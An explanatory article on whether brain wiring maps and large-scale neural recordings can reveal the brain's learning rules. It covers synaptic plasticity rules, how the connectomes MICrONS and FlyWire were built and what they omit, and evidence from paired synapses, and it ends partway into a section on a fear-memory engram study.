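# Can brain wiring maps and large-scale neural recordings reveal how the brain learns?

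## Learning rules, wiring maps and the question for AI

A wiring map, or connectome, shows the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron in the brain of a fruit fly and have reconstructed cubic millimetres of mammalian cortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain. They can also record the activity of very large numbers of neurons at once in living animals. Some people working on artificial intelligence want more of these data because brains learn from much less experience than current AI systems need, and detailed enough data might show how. Sceptics answer that a wiring map shows what a brain has learned but reveals little about how it learned.

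### Synapses and the rules that change them

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when those signals add up to enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to further neurons. A synapse is the contact where one neuron's signal reaches another. A spike arriving at a strong synapse shifts the receiving neuron's voltage more than a spike arriving at a weak one. In *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) define the strength of an excitatory synapse by the size of that shift. They add that strength correlates closely with the volume of the tiny spine on which the synapse sits and the number of receptor molecules there. Plasticity is lasting change in the strength or existence of synapses, and neuroscientists link learning and memory to it.

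A learning rule is the rule by which a synapse changes strength, given the signals that reach it. The best-known family takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb. A Hebbian rule strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. In its simplest form:

Δw = η · x · y

Here w is the strength of the synapse, Δw is the change in that strength, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is the learning rate, which scales the change. The synapse changes only when both neurons are active together.

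Nothing in that formula depends on whether the activity did the animal any good. A three-factor rule adds a third signal, such as dopamine, that can carry this information. Joint activity leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, an "eligibility trace" e, and the strength changes only if the third signal M arrives before the trace fades:

dw/dt = e · M(t)

Dopamine is an obvious candidate for M, because brief bursts of it track reward minus expected reward. When M is negative, the same trace weakens the synapse. Gerstner and colleagues illustrate the timing with a baby who grasps at a bottle of milk and succeeds on the third try. If the trace lasts much less than a second, it fades before the milk comes. If it lasts much longer, the two failed grasps get nearly as much credit as the successful one. The theory therefore predicts traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds for learning simple actions.

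An error-correcting rule requires a target t for the neuron's output:

Δw = η · (t − y) · x

The synapse changes in proportion to the error, t − y, and stops changing when the error reaches zero.

### Credit assignment

A single neuron with a known target is the easy case. Most neurons in a brain are many synapses away from any muscle, and they aren't given individual targets. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which synapses should change, and in which direction, to improve behaviour. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares it to asking which moves in a game of chess did most to win or lose it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes both a spatial side to the problem, which is finding which of the many connections active at one moment mattered, and a temporal side, which is finding which moment mattered.

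Solving this problem requires a teaching signal, which carries information about how neurons or synapses should change. The signal may be one value broadcast to a whole region, as dopamine roughly is, or a different value for each neuron. A broadcast needs little wiring but slows learning in large networks, because when a million neurons share one value, any single neuron's effect on it is hard to distinguish from the noise produced by the others.

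Backpropagation, the standard method in AI, gives every neuron its own value by computing how each connection contributed to an error. It starts from the error at the output and works back one layer at a time. To find a neuron's share of the error, the method multiplies the error of each neuron it feeds by the strength of the connection between them, adds the results, and scales the total by how responsive the neuron itself was. Each connection then changes as in the error-correcting formula, with this share in place of t − y. Calculating all the changes takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass through the network, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026).

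Two features of backpropagation look hard to build from cells. The backward signals have to use exact copies of the forward connection strengths, and learning across time requires the network to store its past activity and replay it in order. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless describes renewed interest in whether the method can help explain learning in the cortex. Some of the machinery might not need to be there from the start. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) reports on MIT research in which randomly connected units, given simple instructions about how and when connections should change, reshaped themselves into a network that learned from data. The matter is open for real brains because the rules that govern plasticity are unknown, as *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network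 Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) states.

A learning rule is only one part of a learning algorithm, the whole procedure by which a brain or network learns. The other parts are teaching signals, goals, architecture and starting wiring. (*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "learning algorithm" more narrowly, for the step that updates the weights.) The distinction matters because fast learning may depend mainly on something other than the rule. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suspects that it depends on the goals. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), he says that AI developers favour mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have built many specific ones that switch on in different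 brain areas at different ages. If he is right, someone could identify the rule at every synapse in the cortex and still not know most of what makes children learn quickly.

### The hope

The case for looking to the brain begins with two gaps between brains and current AI, in data efficiency and power use. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that wants to replace today's training methods, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* (2026). A report by China's state broadcaster, carried by the science site 科学网 as *神经元新发现或将重塑人工智能* (2026), puts the gap at ten thousand times or more for language and image recognition. These estimates are rough, and one comes from a company that raised $180 million to close the gap, but even the lowest is very large. The human brain also uses little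 power, about 20 watts.

The brain's low power use and its ability to learn from little data would not carry over to computers equally well. Some of the power saving comes from the brain's physical parts, which signal slowly at low voltage and keep memory where the computing happens. An algorithm copied onto ordinary chips would not have those advantages. The ability to learn from little data depends much more on the algorithm, so it could in principle move to existing computers.

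In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated how much computing it would take to match a brain from birth to adulthood. He started from an estimate that matching a brain takes about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is 10²⁴ operations. That much computing cost around $10 million in 2019 and was only ten times the amount used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. On these figures, computers are already good enough and only the algorithm is missing, which Byrnes calls a "massive hardware overhang". Whoever found the algorithm could then train a system of transformative ability at a price many companies could afford.

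Byrnes's argument assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, and that people could understand it. He said he did not exactly believe these assumptions. By "plausible" he meant a probability above about 25%. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) presents his own prediction that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI will arrive suddenly, and cites the human brain as proof that such AI can exist.

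AI has already benefited from smaller borrowings from neuroscience. Researchers used data from macaque monkeys to shrink an AI vision model to a tiny fraction of its size, as Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) reports. A team that includes Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology used three ideas from research on the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, to build a planning system that uses far less energy than large neural networks, according to 刘 (2026), in *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法*. Neither result required knowing how the brain's synapses change, so they provide little evidence that AI can be built on the brain's learning rules.

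### Trained parameters and the procedure that trained them

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number analogous to synaptic strength. Training sets the weights, which engineers call the trained parameters and distinguish from the procedure that produced them. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023), a review, lists the goal, the learning rule and the architecture as three components of that procedure that a designer chooses.

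The main objection to using wiring maps to discover how the brain learns is that they show something like trained parameters rather than the learning procedure. Patel raised this with Marblestone, saying that having a connectome "is like seeing the weights". Engineers know a language model's architecture and learning rule because they built it, not because they worked them out from its weights.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the fullest version of the argument. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training the network has millions of weights. Researchers fully understand the code and can inspect every weight, yet they still cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. The paper argues that this is because the weights hold knowledge of the world, which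 is full of particulars that nobody can summarise. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no one is born knowing this or could derive it from a general principle.

The genome has to specify the procedure, which limits how complex it can be. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, much of that redundant, and acts through about 20,000 genes, most of which aren't specific to the brain. The procedure is also more useful than the weights and architecture of a trained network, which only provide a machine for one task. Someone with the learning rule, architecture and goal can train new networks.

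This is partly good news for anyone looking for the brain's algorithm, since it implies that the algorithm is small enough to understand. It also implies that most, though not all, of the detail in an adult's wiring map concerns something else. Lillicrap and Kording advise people who make such maps to study large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, and to worry less about exactly which neuron contacts which. In his reply to Patel, Marblestone similarly treats a wiring map as a huge number of constraints on theories that researchers already have. For example, nobody knows how many kinds of dopamine neuron there are, or whether the front of the cortex connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual ones. A map would settle many such questions at once, while separate experiments would take very long. But his examples concern architecture and teaching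 signals, so the objection still largely holds for the learning rule itself.

### Two rules, one result

A small example shows why. A neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has to learn to output 2 when the input is (1, 0) and −1 when the input is (0, 1). Both weights start at 0.

Suppose first that the synapses follow the error-correcting rule with a learning rate of 0.5. The input (1, 0) gives an output of 0 where the target is 2, so the error is 2 and w₁ rises by half of that, to 1. The next time, the error is 1 and w₁ rises to 1.5, then to 1.75. Meanwhile, w₂ goes to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. Each pass through the two inputs halves the remaining distance to the final weights, 2 and −1.

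Suppose instead that both weights change at random, and that a change is kept only if it reduces the total squared error, (2 − w₁)² + (−1 − w₂)². A first random change of (+0.6, +0.3) lowers the error from 5 to 3.65, so it is kept, even though it moves w₂ away from −1. A second, (−0.4, −0.2), would raise the error to 4.45, so it is undone. Two more changes, (+0.5, −0.9) and (+1.2, −0.3), both lower the error and are kept.

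| Step | Error-correcting rule (w₁, w₂) | Random changes (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.75) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| 3 | (1.75, −0.875) | (1.1, −0.6) |
| 4 | (1.875, −0.938) | (2.3, −0.9) |
| After long training | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Both rules end at the weights (2, −1), so even a perfect measurement of the final weights could not show which rule produced them. It would still count against rules that could not have produced those weights, such as the plain Hebbian rule. Under that rule, a neuron that starts with zero weights has zero output, so its weights never change.

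A record of the weights during learning would easily distinguish the two rules. Under the error-correcting rule, the weights move in a straight line and never overshoot. Under the rule that uses random changes, they wander, and w₁ goes past 2. The rules also use different teaching signals, since the first requires the size and sign of each error and the second requires only whether the result got better or worse.

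The example favours the sceptics in one respect, because only one pair of weights solves the task. Brains have so many synapses that many different settings would probably work equally well. Different learning rules may then lead to different settings and so leave some trace in the final wiring.

How far real data can improve on this toy case depends on three questions. Does a circuit's wiring determine its activity, so that someone with the map could work out what the circuit does? Do maps, recordings and experiments together identify the learning rule, or do several rules fit the data equally well? How many years would it take to gather data good enough to decide?

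## How wiring maps are made and what they record

Making a wiring map destroys the tissue it describes. Researchers preserve a piece of brain chemically, cut it into thousands of slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope and use software to follow every neuron from slice to slice. One of the largest maps, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams at three institutions built it, and quotes Francis Crick, who in 1979 gave a wiring diagram of that size as an example of something impossible.

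### From tissue to images

Researchers first fix the brain tissue with chemicals to hold its cells in place, then apply a stain containing a heavy metal such as osmium to make the cell membranes visible to an electron beam. They use electrons because an ordinary light microscope blurs anything much smaller than 200 nanometres. The finest branches of a fly's neurons are less than 200 nanometres across, and the gap at a synapse is about 10 to 20 nanometres wide, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which maps a female fly's brain and nerve cord. Electrons have far shorter wavelengths than light, so they can resolve much finer detail, as Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain in *From Pixels to Minds*.

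For MICrONS, a machine took 12 days to cut the block into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and collect them on tape. People watched in shifts around the clock, ready to stop the knife, because losing several slices in a row would interrupt the tracing of every axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) that crossed the gap. Five automated microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices, producing two petabytes of images with a resolution of about 4 nanometres.

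Some teams scan the face of a solid block of tissue, remove a very thin layer and scan again. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, ran seven microscopes this way for 13 months to image the central nervous system of a male fly. Their images have a resolution of 8 nanometres in all three directions. In MICrONS, by contrast, each slice is ten times as thick as the finest detail visible within it.

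Software then has to align the images. The part of the MICrONS volume that the team processed consisted of about 95 million image tiles. Software stitched together the tiles of each slice, roughly aligned the slices, and used neural networks to estimate how far each pixel had shifted between adjacent slices. The software could correct the distortion around folds in the tissue but couldn't restore the tissue hidden inside them, and large folds caused most of the tracing errors. A knife change during cutting also split the volume in two. The larger part contains 65 percent of the slices, and all the proofreading so far has been done there.

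### From images to neurons

Tracing a neuron means deciding which points in the image stack belong to the same cell. The MICrONS software estimated whether neighbouring points belonged together, then joined the most strongly linked points into larger and larger pieces. Google's software for the fly maps instead starts from a single pixel and spreads outwards, adding whatever belongs to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*).

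Another network detects synapses and assigns each one a sending and a receiving cell. In MICrONS it detected 524 million. To check its accuracy, people marked 8,611 synapses by hand. The network had detected 89 percent of these, and 96 percent of its detections were real.

Proofreading means correcting the tracing software's errors. Some errors break one neuron into several pieces, and others fuse two neurons into one. By September 2024, people and correction software had made 1,046,656 edits to MICrONS. Dendrites needed few corrections, because software had already assigned about 99 percent of the inputs on them to the right cell. Axons are thinner and longer, and each took roughly 100 to 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, so a single axon can take from a day to two weeks. Only 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons that the team has separated from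 their neighbours have proofread axons. Even after careful tracing, some of an axon's targets remain unidentified. One well-traced neuron makes 1,412 outgoing synapses, of which 1,053 lead to an identifiable cell and 359 to stray fragments.

Fly brains are small enough for people to check every neuron. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate that proofreading FlyWire, their map of a female fly's brain, took 33 person-years. The map is less complete for synapses. Software detected about 130 million, but only 54.5 million have been matched to identified neurons on both sides. Most of the rest sit on tiny neuron branches that nobody has reattached to a cell. The share of synapses with both sides identified is 40 percent in the male fly and 18 percent in the female brain-and-cord map.

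These losses rarely hide a strong connection entirely. If a map captures 40 percent of synapses at random, the chance of missing a connection made of ten synapses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, compared with 60 percent for a connection made of one. Dorkenwald and colleagues also ignore connections with fewer than five synapses in most of their analyses, to avoid counting false ones. This is sensible for working out a circuit's layout but less helpful for studying learning, because a learning rule acts on individual synapses and such a map is most likely to lack the weak connections.

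### The main maps

The first map of a whole nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*, dates to 1986 (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). It took a decade of work by hand, whereas by 2021 researchers had completed eight worm maps in two years, as Jain and Lichtman note. A map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. It is the largest complete map by number of neurons.

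Among vertebrates, the larval zebrafish is the closest to having a complete wiring map. *Fish1* (2025) covers the brain and the front of the spinal cord of a seven-day-old fish, but no zebrafish map has yet been fully proofread. A five-day-old larva's brain measures at most 700 by 450 by 320 micrometres, according to *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain*. The main human sample, H01, is a fragment of cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman during epilepsy surgery, according to PetaPixel's *Groundbreaking Images Reveal the Human Brain at Nanoscale Resolution* (2024).

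| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Volume | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 302 | About 10,000 | Whole animal is about 1 mm long | 1986 | MRC LMB; Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain (FlyWire) | 139,255 | 54.5 million between identified neurons | 0.0175 mm³, counting only tissue that contains synapses | 2024 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
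| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 | 125 million between identified neurons | 0.082 mm³ | 2026 | MRC LMB; Januszewski and Jain; Berg and colleagues |
| Larval zebrafish, brain and front of spinal cord | Over 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million | Brain fits in a box of 0.1 mm³ | 2025 (preprint) | *Fish1* |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 84,035 separated neurons, among over 200,000 cells | 524 million detected | About 0.93 mm³ | 2025 | Bae and colleagues |
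| Human cortex (H01) | About 57,000 cells of all kinds | 150 million | About 1 mm³ | 2024 | PetaPixel |

The synapse counts aren't strictly comparable. The fly figures leave out synapses with an unidentified cell at either end, while the MICrONS figure includes them. A fly synapse also usually has one sending site and several receiving sites, and the maps count each sending-receiving pair separately.

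MICrONS was the largest wiring diagram of a mammalian brain when it came out in April 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Larger mammalian volumes are in preparation. The Harvard project in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) aims to image 10 cubic millimetres and map the mouse's hippocampal formation. A whole mouse brain is 50 times larger than that, and imaging it at the MICrONS resolution would produce roughly an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) of images. The Allen Institute, a MICrONS partner, plans to reconstruct motor circuits in mice and monkeys and the basal ganglia of mice. Highfield's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* reports that Nuno da Costa, a researcher at the institute, said in 2025 that it could already show a centimetre-sized section of a mouse hemisphere at the MICrONS resolution. A map requires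 thousands of consecutive sections like this, with the neurons traced through them.

The chosen regions are promising for studying learning because the hippocampus has a role in memory and the basal ganglia receive a large share of the brain's dopamine. Visual cortex was a less obvious place to look for a learning rule, but it was convenient for comparing wiring with activity.

### Activity and wiring from the same animal

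MICrONS includes such a comparison. While the mouse was alive, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in its visual cortex by calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent indicator that brightens when a neuron is active. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports footage, videos of journeys through a virtual environment, and moving artificial patterns.

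The recordings consist of 14 scans made over about a week, each with around 84 minutes of video. No scan covered all the neurons, so many pairs of neurons in the map were never recorded at the same time. All the recorded neurons were excitatory, because the mouse's inhibitory neurons lacked the indicator.

Experts matched 15,439 recorded neurons by hand to their counterparts in the electron microscope images, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks. Two automatic methods produced the same match for 29,620 neurons, and these shared matches were the same as the experts' 89 percent of the time. Far fewer neurons have both known activity and a fully corrected axon. For the main study comparing wiring with activity, the team proofread the complete axons and dendrites of 85 excitatory neurons.

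The mouse had no task to learn. Each scan showed six of the clips ten times, but this was to check that neurons responded reliably. The data are therefore well suited to studying how a neuron's connections relate to what it responds to, but not to studying how those connections formed.

Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project avoids the problem of partial coverage. It combines activity from across the brain of one young zebrafish, recorded during a set of behaviours, with the wiring of the same brain. A preliminary version is public.

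### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

Electron microscopes show membranes in fine detail but identify very few molecules. Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that researchers can image its fine structure with a light microscope, which can detect coloured labels. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water, moving everything in the tissue apart in proportion. The microscope can then distinguish structures that were too close together for visible light to separate. By attaching a label to a particular protein, researchers can also find out which synapses or cells contain it. Jain and Lichtman single out a method called LICONN, which shows both wiring and molecules in the same tissue.

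Protein barcodes address the tracing problem. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a version developed by E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation. Genetic tools make each neuron produce a random subset of 18 protein tags, which spread through its branches. Researchers stain for the tags a few at a time and photograph the tissue after each round. If an axon fades out and a fragment with the same tags begins nearby, software can join the two without human help.

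With each tag either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If all were equally common, a given pair of neurons would match by chance only once in 262,144 cases. Matches would still be frequent across a large volume. Among 84,035 neurons, the number separated so far in MICrONS, the share with at least one double would be:

1 − e^(−84,035 / 262,144) ≈ 27%

That is tolerable, because software only has to tell apart the fragments near a break. But the calculation is optimistic, since real tags won't be equally common and some will be hard to read. E11 Bio hopes to reach millions or even billions of combinations for a whole mouse brain.

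Barcodes mainly save labour on proofreading, which by Payne's account makes up over 95 percent of the cost of a mouse map. They add no direct information about how synapses work. The molecular labels add some, but researchers have to choose them in advance. E11 Bio can image just over 20 separate channels, including the barcodes, in tissue that contains thousands of kinds of protein. Its evidence in 2024 was a pilot study of part of a mouse's hippocampus, and it was still planning the whole-brain version.

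### What the maps leave out

A finished map gives each neuron's shape, position and probable type, the neurons it connects to, and the number and size of the synapses between them. No map records change over time, and most also omit receptor types, ion channels, neuropeptides, the action of neuromodulators, most electrical synapses and much of what glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) do.

The three-factor rule, dw/dt = e · M(t), helps show which of the map's omissions matter for learning. The size of each synapse gives a rough estimate of its strength, w, when the animal died. The map does not record the trace e, the third signal M or the rate of change dw/dt.

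Receptors, the proteins through which a neuron detects chemicals released by other neurons, have the most direct bearing on the trace. The same chemical can have different effects through different receptors. The NMDA receptor, for example, lets calcium in only when the sending neuron has released its transmitter and the receiving neuron is already active, so it can detect the joint activity that a Hebbian rule depends on. Dopamine receptors come in types that can push plasticity in opposite directions. Two synapses of the same size and in the same position could follow different learning rules because their receptors differ, and an electron microscope image wouldn't show this. Expansion microscopy, one of the newer methods, could help a great deal because it can show where a chosen receptor is.

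Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, adjust how neurons and synapses behave, often over a wide area. Software can already predict from the images which fly neurons release them. Dorkenwald and colleagues have predictions for six transmitters, including dopamine and serotonin. These predictions assume that each neuron releases only one transmitter, but some fly neurons release several. Such predictions show where the third signal, M, might come from and which cells it might reach. Neither they nor any label on dead tissue can show when the signal arrives or what event triggers it. Similar limits apply to neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that also act as signals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe coverage of both kinds of signal as sparse, even in recordings from living animals.

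Ion channels are pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, and they determine how readily the neuron fires. They affect learning less directly, but every learning rule that uses the receiving neuron's activity depends on them. If two neurons with the same inputs have different channels, one may fire while the other stays silent, and a Hebbian rule would then change only the synapses of the neuron that fired. Expansion microscopy can label channels too.

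Electrical synapses are channels that carry current directly between neurons, without a chemical transmitter. FlyWire omits them because its images aren't sharp enough, but Dorkenwald and colleagues expect a future, higher-resolution dataset to include them. Glia are visible in the images, and the MICrONS software traced many of them well, but proofreaders of the female fly brain corrected only a few of one type. More proofreading would largely correct their shapes but would not reveal the chemical signals they send. Nobody knows how much the missing electrical synapses or glial data matter for learning, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat the functional importance of both as an open question.

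Researchers are already adding some of the molecular information that wiring maps lack. *Fish1* combines electron microscopy with light microscopy of the same fish, and genetic labels identify about 40,000 of its neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. The labels show whether each of these neurons makes its partners more or less likely to fire, but not how its synapses change.

Wiring maps don't record change over time, which is their most serious omission for studying learning. Better imaging can't fix this, because fixation stops every process that a learning rule describes. Researchers can map several animals at different stages of learning and compare them, which works best where brains are nearly identical before training. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that strong connections and the number of cells of each type largely agreed between two maps of female flies, so a large effect of training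 might stand out in much of the brain. The principal neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells, are an exception. Their wiring varies a great deal from one fly to the next, so it would take many maps to distinguish the effect of training from ordinary variation.

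## What preserved tissue shows about past learning

Comparing certain synapses in preserved tissue can give evidence of how they changed, although the tissue can't show the change happening. One axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite, a branch on which a neuron receives its inputs. Both synapses receive the same spikes and sit on the same receiving neuron, so x and y in the Hebbian formula are the same for both. If a Hebbian rule sets the size of synapses, the two should end up similar in size. Two synapses that one axon makes on different neurons share x but not y, which makes them a natural control.

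### Two synapses with the same history

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found ten such pairs in a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. They added seven from two other rats and compared the volumes of the spine heads, which track synaptic strength closely. In the typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was 8.3 percent of their mean, even though spine heads in the tissue ranged over a factor of 60 in volume. Seventeen pairs drawn at random would be this closely matched about once in 5,000 tries. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the typical figure was 39 percent, and the sizes were no more alike than those of random pairs. Synapse size therefore depends on the receiving side as well as the axon, as a Hebbian rule requires.

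Bartol and colleagues calculated that this precision allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits of information per synapse. It also constrains the learning rule. A spike often fails to release any transmitter at a synapse, so two synapses that receive identical spikes still have different experiences over a short period. Suppose that each spike triggers release with probability p. To bring the relative variation down to a level CV, the synapse has to average over n spikes:

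n = (1 − p) / (p · CV²)

With p = 0.1 and the observed CV of 0.083, n is about 1,306 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. With p = 0.5, it is 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. Other sources of noise would lengthen these times. Synapse sizes would not match so closely if the learning rule let every few spikes overwrite them.

Seventeen is a small sample, though, and the paired synapses were only a few micrometres apart. Plasticity at one synapse can affect its neighbours, so the pairs might match because they are close together rather than because they had the same activity.

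Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) could check this in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* because their block of mouse visual cortex was large enough to contain pairs of synapses on different branches of the same two neurons. They mapped the connections among 334 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in its upper layers. Of the 1,735 connections, 160 consisted of exactly two synapses, and in half of these pairs the synapses were more than 46.5 micrometres apart.

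The two spine volumes were only moderately correlated (0.42). In the statistical model that best explained this, each synapse is in either a small or a large state, with continuous variation within each state, and a typical large synapse has about 4.5 times the volume of a typical small one. Both synapses were small in 49 percent of pairs and both were large in 33 percent. The other 18 percent were mixed, compared with the roughly 49 percent expected if the two synapses' states were independent. The continuous variation was not correlated. The states matched more strongly in distant pairs (0.75) than in near ones (0.53), so influence between neighbours can't be the main cause.

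This result is more striking because distant synapses have only roughly the same history. *Precise Synaptic Efficacy Alignment Suggests Potentiation Dominated Learning*, a modelling paper, cites evidence that the form of plasticity can change with a synapse's distance from the cell body.

Dorkenwald and colleagues tentatively prefer the view that activity flips each synapse between two stable states, while spontaneous fluctuations produce the rest of the variation in synapse size. Learning might instead push synapses towards an upper or a lower limit, where they gather without any switch. The difference matters for comparisons with AI because artificial networks usually learn by accumulating very small changes, which a two-state synapse would have to store somewhere other than in its size. But the evidence for two states is fairly weak. The test for two separate peaks only just reached statistical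 significance (p = 0.04), and the peaks disappeared when the team included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the block. That could be because those axons come from many cell types, each with its own range of synapse sizes.

### How much of a circuit shows signs of strengthening

Larger samples of synapse pairs allow a rough estimate of how much of a circuit Hebbian learning could have shaped. In *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex*, Motta, Berning and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,290 pairs from the touch-sensing cortex of an untrained 28-day-old mouse. They reasoned that if activity strengthens two synapses until neither can grow further, they will end up large and similar in size, and that if it weakens them to a lower limit, they will end up small and similar.

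Between 16 and 20 percent of pairs were large and similar, and 15 to 19 percent were small and similar. These figures are upper bounds, because many pairs would fall into the same ranges by chance. The excess over random pairing was only 3.6 to 3.9 percent of all pairs for the large group and 3.0 to 3.4 percent for the small one. For axons from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, at most 16 percent of pairs could have been strengthened to their limit and stayed that way.

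Another possible explanation is that some types of neuron simply make large synapses. Motta and colleagues tested this by comparing synapses that one axon made on different dendrites, and found no excess similarity. They acknowledge that it is harder to exclude the possibility that the circuit may be changing all the time, so that at any moment only some synapses have reached a limit while the rest are still growing or shrinking. If so, the 84 percent would include connections that learning had changed. The count would also miss a synapse that had grown by half and stopped.

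Similar sizes are weak evidence for a Hebbian rule in particular. Paired synapses would normally also share the error t − y in an error-correcting rule, the signal M in a three-factor rule and the neuron's error value in backpropagation, so all of these rules would change both synapses in the same direction by similar amounts. The results are evidence against rules that change each synapse independently at random, like the trial-and-error rule that reached the weights (2, −1). Under that rule, only their combined strength would affect the error, so one synapse could grow while the other shrank.

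Equal changes also don't guarantee equal sizes. If two synapses start at 0.1 and 0.3 and each gains 0.5, they finish at 0.6 and 0.8, still 0.2 apart. Matches as close as those in the rat hippocampus suggest that the synapses started at similar sizes, reached a common limit or follow a rule that gradually erases differences in their starting sizes.

### Neurons with similar responses connect more often

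The MICrONS data, which combine wiring and activity from one mouse, can be used to test which neurons connect at all. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, studied 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 of the neurons they contact. To compare what two neurons respond to, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity, ran it on 250 new ten-second video clips and correlated the predicted responses. In other mice, they checked that the network's correlations agreed with those from real recordings.

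Neurons with similar responses might connect more often only because their branches run close together. To control for this, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with bystanders, whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but received no synapse from it. The partners' responses resembled the neuron's more than the bystanders' did. This pattern, which neuroscientists call like-to-like connectivity, held within and across layers and between visual areas. Among 6,608 connected pairs, those with more similar responses also tended to have more and larger synapses. The visual features that two neurons preferred helped predict whether nearby branches formed a synapse, but the positions in the visual field to which they responded did not.

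A Hebbian rule would produce like-to-like connectivity if synapses between neurons that fire together grow and the others shrink. But the connections could also cause the similar responses, because a neuron that receives strong input from another tends to fire when the other does. Development could also produce the pattern before the animal has seen anything. Genes could give a group of neurons matching surface molecules, which help them connect, and similar inputs, which make them respond alike. The comparison with bystanders rules out accidents of position, but it can't rule out this molecular matching, because all the data come from one adult brain at one time.

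Ding and colleagues also provide evidence that learning rules other than Hebb's could produce the pattern. Artificial networks they trained on a simple classification task developed like-to-like connections about as strong as those in the mouse. Engineers normally train such networks with backpropagation, which doesn't specifically favour joint activity. The networks also reproduced a subtler feature of the mouse data: neurons that receive input from the same cell resemble each other more than their individual similarity to that cell would predict. Removing like-to-like connections harmed performance more than removing random ones. Any rule that trains a network well on the task may therefore produce such connections. If so, they are evidence about what visual circuits need, but only weak evidence about how those circuits learn.

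### Neurons tagged during a frightening experience

None of these animals had a known learning episode that researchers could match to the tissue. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) created one by giving mice foot shocks in an unfamiliar place, which teaches the animals to fear that place. A genetic switch tagged neurons that were highly active around that time with an enzyme that electron microscopes can detect. The switch worked only when the mice also received a drug. A week later, the team imaged the pathway from hippocampal area CA3 to area CA1. Each image stack contained about 200,000 synapses.

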